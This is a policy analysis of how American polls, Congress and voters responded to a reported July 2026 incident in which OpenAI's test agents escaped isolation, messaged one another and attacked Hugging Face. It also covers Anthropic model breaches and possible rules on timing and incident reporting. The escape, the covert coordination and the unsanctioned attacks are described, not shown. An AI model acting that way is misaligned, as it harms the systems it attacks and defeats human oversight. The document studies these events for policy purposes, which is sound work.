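Americans were already worried about artificial intelligence (AI) in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. Polls since then show little change that anyone can trace to the break-in. By early December Congress had passed no AI safety law in response, and the companies' main new commitments were voluntary. The restrictions voters approved that autumn were on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

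### The incidents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task without a person directing each step. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing on hacking tasks escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage give these dates. An independent investigation published on 26 August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They were among about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

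On 30 July Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and rare, and they suggested that worse could follow, but the public learned of some of them only months later. They damaged computer systems, so television had no wreckage or evacuated town to show.

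Much of the news in September came from inside the industry, as company leaders called for slower development and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news of the calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Polls from September therefore cannot separate reactions to the break-in from reactions to the warnings.

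### Alarm before the break-in

In July 2023, three years before the incidents, YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent to speed it up. In the same poll, 86 per cent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and three in four Democrats and Republicans thought it could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

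The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* dates the 52 per cent to June 2026, a month before the break-in. Jobs were a large part of the worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 9 June, 53 per cent feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.

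Chapman University's annual survey of American fears put AI in the top ten for the first time in 2026, with fear of AI "harming the political process" third and "hurting the economy" seventh. The widely reported results came out in October, but Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) says that Chapman collected the data in the spring, so the July incidents cannot have affected them. The results also do not show that fear had risen because, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, Chapman had never asked about AI before.

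### Polls after the break-in

Quinnipiac University offers the clearest comparison because it asked the same question in March and September. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But the question covers only daily life, so it could miss people who came to fear runaway agents without expecting to encounter one.

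Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March whether AI has a negative impact on society. The share who said yes rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. The margin on the difference between two polls of that size is about four points, so the rise could be chance. The August poll also came after the break-in, so it does not show what people thought beforehand.

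The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in another Ipsos poll, conducted in October for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. Half the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, whereas almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side, so the 18-point increase from the previous month's poll doesn't show that opinion shifted by that much.

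Questions about the pace of development are just as sensitive to wording.

| Pollster | When | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for the think tank | July 2023, 1,001 people | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Politico | Published 16 September 2026 | Pause more advanced models or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | To 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing down be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
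| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Four options on pace | 30% stop until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The Politico figures come from Common Dreams, a progressive news site, and the AP-NORC figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In polls published within a few weeks of one another, support for stopping or slowing ranged from 48 to 77 per cent. That range is far wider than any change the same pollster measured over time, so the fall from 72 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026 is not evidence that alarm has faded. Comparing the 2023 figure with Quinnipiac's would suggest that alarm had grown.

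Poll results on extinction vary even more. In September, 73 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 63 per cent told Politico there was at least a moderate risk of it. In October, only 33 per cent in the ABC poll called the risk of extinction "high". In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, which is closer to what happened in July. I know of no earlier poll that asked that question, so I cannot tell whether the incidents raised the figure.

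Even after the break-in, Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised the network's September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Members of both parties worry about AI, Democrats more than Republicans. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. President Trump had by then called the warnings a "hoax", which may have widened the gap, but Democrats may also have been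 more worried to begin with.

American opinion on AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*. The article reports one suggested explanation, that Americans have heard too often from AI developers that the technology could kill everyone. Gallup's researcher said he could not yet explain the pattern.

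### Pauses, bills and an accord

The companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. On 28 August it restarted its largest planned training run, which it had also put on hold. In late September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October. OpenAI made each of these decisions itself and could reverse them without anyone's approval.

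Congress had several AI bills before it by mid-September, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Their bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among safety advocates and some Democrats. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models. Another bipartisan pair, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the government to have the power to order shutdowns.

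All of these bills had sponsors from both parties, like the rail-safety bill that stalled after the East Palestine derailment. None had enough support to reach a vote. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He feared that a moratorium would give China the lead.

The sponsors also had little time before the November elections. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the pre-election window "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent to a narrower kill-switch bill, which would leave companies in control of the switch, because he thought anything larger was impossible before the elections. The most senior negotiations, between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold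 (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that his committee could no longer take up a bill before the election.

On the same day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety. If Edelman was right that a visible official act reassures people whether or not it changes anything, concern should have eased in October. Polls can't show whether it did, because no pollster asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the signing.

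State governments moved faster than Congress. The National Law Review expects laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the standard companies must meet. Rules in California and Colorado on software that makes decisions about people take effect on 1 January 2027, but they address a different danger from the one that appeared in July.

The table classifies the responses by legal form and by who could end them.

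| Response | Date | Kind | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | August and September 2026 | Pledge | The company |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Pledge | Any company that signed |
| Obernolte–Trahan, Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills | Before Congress in September 2026 | Pending bills | They lapse when this Congress ends |
| Halt to new data-centre permits in Texas | 2026 | Executive act | The governor |
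| Local votes against data centres | 3 November 2026 | Law in some places, advice in others | Local voters or councils |
| State rules on automated decisions | In force from 1 January 2027 | Law | State legislatures |

### The November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. High prices and an unpopular war with Iran dominated the campaign, and AI came up mostly in connection with data centres.

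Voters could act on data centres directly through local ballot measures. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 measures in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio, though other trackers give slightly different totals. Voters went against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums, energy limits and non-binding advisory votes.

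Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Before the vote, the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, had changed sides and said the state would stop issuing permits. An advocacy group found that some permits were still going through, and the state then shut down its automatic system. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a halt "in name only". She has promised her own moratorium.

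In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Other reports describe the same question as covering "AI and data centers" together. If so, voters worried about rogue agents and voters worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Earlier CBS polling, however, had traced the opposition to concerns about the environment and local resources.

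### Proposals for the new Congress

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,705 adults that ended on 9 November, just after the election, nine in ten wanted Congress to focus on the cost of living in its first hundred days. Smaller shares chose AI regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*. Only 28 per cent thought the Democrats had the better approach to regulating AI, and 20 per cent the Republicans, so neither party's reputation on the subject gives it much of a mandate.

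The proposals have nonetheless become stricter. Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its Republican sponsor. Trahan has also drafted a bill to make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

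House members have taken some steps that require no legislation. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but there is no penalty for ignoring the request. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on its response. The caucus might preserve some expertise after news coverage fades, but it has no regulatory powers. There was still no agreement on a special committee, partly because incoming chairs did not want to lose jurisdiction.

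Even a united Democratic party could not pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The National Law Review concludes that comprehensive legislation may not pass before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident.

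Lawmakers can get around the difficulty of passing a standalone bill by attaching measures to a must-pass one, and the annual defence act was before Congress in November. But the AI measures they were trying to attach to it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Those measures gained momentum from a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that was unrelated to the July break-in.

The mood in early December was more hopeful than these obstacles suggest. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits. She was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws. A new group called Irreplaceable was starting a seven-figure campaign to halt all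 frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The report found no consensus on what a final law should contain.

### Has attention faded, revived or moved?

Coverage of a single break-in would probably have disappeared by October. If it had faded as fast as Belgian newspapers' coverage of Fukushima, about 3 per cent would have been left after eighty days. But AI safety was still in the news in December because new events kept occurring: Anthropic's disclosures, the September warnings, OpenAI's second pause, the accord, the election and the Nvidia scandal. The fires and spills that followed the *Exxon Valdez* similarly helped the bill it prompted. But those later spills all involved the problem the bill addressed, whereas a chip scandal or a vote on a data centre can divert legislators to other issues.

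Attention to AI seems to have moved towards data centres and jobs. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and local voters can stop them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safer AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for "a fear and an angst" about losing jobs and paying more for energy. The AP-NORC poll also found concern about jobs. About eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to protect workers, about as many as said so of keeping AI under human control.

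Fear for jobs has also risen more clearly than fear of AI in general. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Most of that year came before the break-in, so the incidents are unlikely to be the main cause. The fear may also be greater than job losses so far justify. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 job cuts in October, the lowest monthly figure of 2026.

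The polls cannot show whether alarm itself has begun to fade. If the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series was real and came from the incidents, and it faded as quickly as British opposition did after Chernobyl, about one point would be left after five months. At the slower average rate for the eleven countries that Hohenemser and Renn studied, about two points would be left. A poll of 1,300 people cannot distinguish one point from two. To detect a fall from 39 to 37.5 per cent, pollsters would have to question about 8,000 people each time.

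A count of news stories or searches since July could give a clearer picture of whether alarm has faded, provided it separated the break-in from data centres, jobs and chips. Otherwise, the total could rise even if interest in the break-in had disappeared. The strict, five-year form of the hypothesis cannot be tested on these incidents until July 2031.

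## When should rules be proposed after an AI accident?

Writers on AI policy give four answers. Lawmakers could draft bills beforehand and pass them within weeks of an accident, adopt a temporary measure while an inquiry works, pass a law now that takes effect when a defined incident happens, or wait until they understand the technology better. These answers are partly compatible because they suit different kinds of rule. In the United States, the best timing also depends heavily on how soon after the accident the next must-pass bill and the next election come.

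Much of the debate is about "warning shots", accidents that do limited harm but reveal a far greater danger. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that rules that now look politically impossible, such as pauses or mandatory oversight, may become open to discussion only after such an accident. Others doubt that an accident alone would persuade people. The campaigner Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls it a fantasy that people will see a small disaster and then readily accept what safety advocates propose.

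### Drafting the bill beforehand

The case for drafting rules before an accident is that policy windows close before anyone can write a good law, so legislators adopt whatever text already exists. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of coolant gases. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to accept it. They recommend settling the main obligations in advance but writing the rest in modules, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis.

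*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, gives American examples of proposals written before a crisis. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The law still took more than a year to pass after the hack. gabsherm acknowledges that the proposals came from people inside government, so they are weak evidence of what outside campaigners can achieve.

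A bill written before an accident may fit only the accident its drafters imagined. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is an example. The text published by Rep. Lieu's office, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill still might not have covered the attack, because it excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing", where this one began, and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI had not released the model involved.

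Amending a bill once its sponsors know what happened is usually easier than writing a new one. The Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days, and then every year. Those updates could extend the act to unreleased models, but the update clause does not mention the exclusion for testing.

Writing rules quickly also leads to drafting errors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, points out that a court could strike down the bill's federal safety duties and leave its ban on state rules in place. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

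Having a text ready did not bring quick passage in 2026. Four months after its introduction, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee.

### A temporary measure, followed by an inquiry

Supporters of a temporary measure accept that alarm fades, but doubt that anyone knows the right remedy in the first weeks after an accident. If an AI agent escaped from a test, for example, Congress might ban companies from testing such agents on computers connected to the internet until an inquiry had reported its findings. The idea comes more from scholars of financial regulation than from people who write about AI. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued after the 2008 crisis that laws passed in a financial emergency should expire unless a later legislature, with better information, renews them.

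The plan's weakness is that when the measure expires, few voters will be paying attention but the companies will be. It may lapse whatever the inquiry found, or legislators may renew it out of habit. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the 2001 PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The ban on offshore oil leasing had to be renewed every year and lasted more than 25 years.

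One reply is to keep the measure in force until a regulator adopts permanent rules, which gives companies that dislike it a reason to want those rules finished. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island similarly stayed shut until its owner could satisfy the regulator. The restart took six years, though, so such a measure probably also needs a final date, set well after the inquiry is due to report and away from an election.

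### Triggers written in advance

A third group would make the difficult decisions before any accident, when nobody is panicking and no particular company is in trouble. Bank regulation already works this way. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and Wilkinson and colleagues note that any bank scoring above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. For AI, they propose agreed "red lines" and emergency powers with defined conditions, subject to democratic control.

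Some AI companies have similar policies, under which they test a model for dangerous abilities before release and apply stricter safeguards as those abilities grow. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that these policies closely match the prevention and warning phases of China's national emergency framework, and suggests that China could build on them.

The American bills are only partly automatic. Under the Kill Switch Act, companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists loss of control among the covered incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that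 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50.

A badly defined trigger either misses the accident or shuts down a harmless system. Legislators also have to pass the trigger when there may be little pressure to pass anything. They can't easily set it by counting incidents, either. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate statistically how far particular AI harms had spread, and concluded that their models were inadequate without a panel of experts to interpret the results.

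A bad definition would do less damage if the threshold were low for a light duty, such as filing a report, and high for a shutdown. Appeals would also help. Under the Kill Switch Act, as summarised by the site PolicyRisk, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the government five days to decide. Lawmakers can use the pressure created by one accident to pass a trigger that applies to the next, which is in effect what Lieu and Moran are attempting.

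### Waiting for better knowledge

People who want to wait think that early rules are likely to address the wrong problem. *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it* (Edesess, 2026), an opinion article in China Daily's Hong Kong edition, quotes an Alibaba policy executive who called the present state of knowledge "common ignorance". Alibaba develops AI and would gain from a delay, but the lack of knowledge is real. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, notes that within two weeks predictions swung from Anthropic dominating the industry permanently to open-source models winning. It argues that rules designed at one of those moments might not suit the next.

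Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* makes a related criticism of safety advocates. The policy window opened in 2022, before most of the large-scale dangers had appeared, so it invited laws about technologies that did not yet exist.

Uncertainty about AI may never end, and waiting for it to end favours whoever holds the evidence, usually the companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. *Radical Optionality* adds that governments need years to build the capacity to regulate well, so a government that waits for certainty may be unable to act on it when it comes. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, likewise advises against delaying monitoring until AI has an equivalent of the early internet worm after which cybersecurity became a government concern.

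The best approach is to separate rules that limit AI from rules that produce information about it. Someone can oppose a licensing system in 2027 and still want companies to report accidents. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* says that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks.

### A calendar for one accident

Suppose that an American company is testing an AI agent, and on 1 March 2027 the agent escapes and disables the appointment systems of hospitals in six states for four days. The hospitals report it as an ordinary cyberattack. The company traces the attack to its own agent on day 10 but doesn't tell the public until 1 April.

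The table shows how much of the extra alarm would remain if it peaked on 1 April and faded as opposition to nuclear power did after Chernobyl. The lower figure uses a half-life of 3.3 months, from the British Gallup series, and the higher one uses a half-life of just under a year, from the eleven countries that Hohenemser and Renn studied.

| Time since the accident | What happens | Extra alarm left | What each approach can do |
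|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Hospital systems fail | None yet | Nothing, because nobody knows that AI was involved |
| Day 10 | The company finds the cause | None yet | A trigger starts the clock for a report, if Congress has already passed one |
| Day 32 | The company tells the public | 100% | Sponsors introduce the drafted bill, and a trigger could allow a shutdown order |
| Month 2 | An inquiry begins | 81–94% | Sponsors propose a temporary measure |
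| Month 7 | Government funding expires on 30 September | 28–70% | Either bill can go into the funding bill |
| Month 8 | The inquiry reports, if it takes six months | 23–66% | Sponsors revise the drafted bill |
| Month 9 | Congress takes up the annual defence bill | 17–60% | The revised bill can go into it |
| Month 20 | Presidential election, 7 November 2028 | 2–31% | Little beyond hearings |
| Month 22 | A new Congress and president take office | 1–28% | Unpassed bills have lapsed and sponsors must start again |
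| Month 24 | No fixed event | 1–25% | Those who waited propose their first bill |

The drafted bill has a smaller advantage than its supporters might expect. On its own it would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so its most likely route is the funding bill in September. That would give others almost six months to write a rival bill. If Congress passed the drafted bill with the defence bill instead, the rules would still have to be written afterwards. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, which would be due in about June 2028, fifteen months after the accident.

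The temporary measure fits this calendar best if its sponsors choose the expiry date carefully. A one-year measure in the September 2027 funding bill would expire five weeks before the presidential election, when Congress tends to extend existing measures and adjourn. A two-year measure would leave the decision to the new Congress, almost two years after the inquiry's report.

A trigger would help most in the first month, when the other approaches can do nothing. With a 48-hour reporting duty, the government would know about the accident by day 12. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days from the company's discovery, so the government would know by day 25. The Act might not apply, though, because the agent escaped from a test.

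The ranking changes if the accident happens later in the election cycle. If the same events began on 1 August 2028, the public would learn of them in early September, two months before the election, and every unpassed bill would lapse on 3 January. Only a finished text could realistically get into the December defence bill. The attack on Hugging Face happened at a similar point in the 2026 cycle. Nine weeks after it began, Everett and Gold judged that it was too late to pass a bill before the election. Lieu then hoped to pass his bill in the short session after the election, but Senator John Kennedy had already told Everett and Gold that any AI bill would probably be impossible in that session too.

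In this example, people who wait until month 24 would have to legislate with perhaps a quarter of the extra alarm left, or almost none. Laws on other disasters have passed later than that, but they would need another accident, a determined committee chair or a place in a must-pass bill. The National Law Review expects attention in Washington to turn quickly to the 2028 campaign in any case.

The percentages are only illustrative, because polls after the 2026 incidents showed little extra alarm that could fade.

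### How AI differs from reactors and aircraft

Someone usually sees an aircraft crash, and instruments in other countries can detect a radiation release. Workers at a Swedish power station noticed the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. An AI accident may look like an ordinary crime or fault until the company that made the system explains it. Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026, for example, came months after the first incident it described. A company can therefore partly choose when public attention begins, and might prefer a week when bigger news would draw attention away.

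Public alarm depends more on how visible the harm is than on how sophisticated the accident was. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to queues, panic buying and higher prices, and the White House got involved. The hospital accident above would probably be noticed for the same reason, but people would have to blame AI for it rather than the hospitals or foreign hackers.

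Even clear blame may not lead to restrictions. After Anthropic disrupted an attack that used its Claude models in 2025, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defending against such attacks. The LessWrong essay predicts that this argument will turn much of the hostility towards AI into demand for more AI. That is a reasonable worry about cyberattacks, but this shift seems less likely after a nuclear accident, because more reactors would not protect anyone from a damaged one.

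Aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days. No American agency has an equally clear power over AI models, and the two main bills would each give that power to a different department. According to *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, many people called the Trump administration's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 rash or arbitrary. Other countries have even less power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and nineteen countries that host no leading developer. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on what they found. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

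AI incidents are also more frequent than reactor accidents. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten test runs. Frequent incidents could sustain public attention, as later oil spills did for the *Exxon Valdez* bill, or people could get used to them. The LessWrong essay gives armed drones as an example of people getting used to incidents. Police use of drones to drop tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response. A new kind of incident, such as the first death that everyone attributes to an AI agent, would probably revive alarm more than the tenth break-in of a familiar kind.

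AI accidents may also be harder to investigate. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, contrasts AI with air crashes, in which investigators examine every detail and regulators apply what they learn. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press (via CityNews) that as models improve, "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". By the time an eighteen-month inquiry explained a failure, the company might have replaced the model.

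Rules that set specific technical thresholds will go out of date quickly for the same reason. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds. Raising them helps if ordinary systems become more expensive, but it would not cover a dangerous system built cheaply.

### What incident reporting would add

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes companies' existing duties to report AI incidents as narrow and fragmented. The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, which do not have to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most serious incidents, as New York's will from 2027, and neither requires public disclosure. As of May 2026,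 no other jurisdiction had an AI-specific reporting requirement.

The California and EU rules have other gaps, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. Neither set of rules adds up related incidents that are each too small to report, and neither requires reports of near misses. The American nuclear regulator created an office to track such events after Three Mile Island.

When companies don't have to report incidents, researchers depend on the press. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and early 2025, and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also records the miles they drive. With both records, researchers can tell whether the cars are getting more dangerous or there are just more of them. For most kinds of AI, nobody outside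 the companies knows how much people use the systems.

A rising count of AI incidents is hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. AI might have become more dangerous, more people might have used it, or journalists might have taken more interest. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating use and harm separately. If use and the harm per use both rise, they call the problem "escalating" and recommend an urgent response. If use rises while the harm per use falls, existing safeguards may be working.

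Their own example shows that a single company's decision to publish a figure can completely change the apparent trend in such estimates. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The lower estimate of cases rose from two in 2024 to more than 10,000 in 2025, although the number of matching entries rose only from two to twelve. Nearly all the increase must have come from a few entries that summarised large numbers of users, including one that drew on a statement by OpenAI.

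Regular reports could also sustain attention between accidents. A regulator that published its findings every quarter would give journalists something to cover and committees a reason to hold a hearing. In the calendar above, such reports could keep the subject in front of Congress through 2028, after the hospital story had left the news. The new House AI caucus has no such reports and, according to Lau and colleagues, plans to draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

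In 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated imitations of real people, had become "a default business model". Four days later The Guardian ran a headline that attributed a similar finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues use this example to show that authoritative statements can attract a lot of attention and should be made with care. They want panels of experts to place each type of harm in a stage, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic, much as health agencies do for epidemics, and to match each stage to a response such as audits or compulsory reporting.
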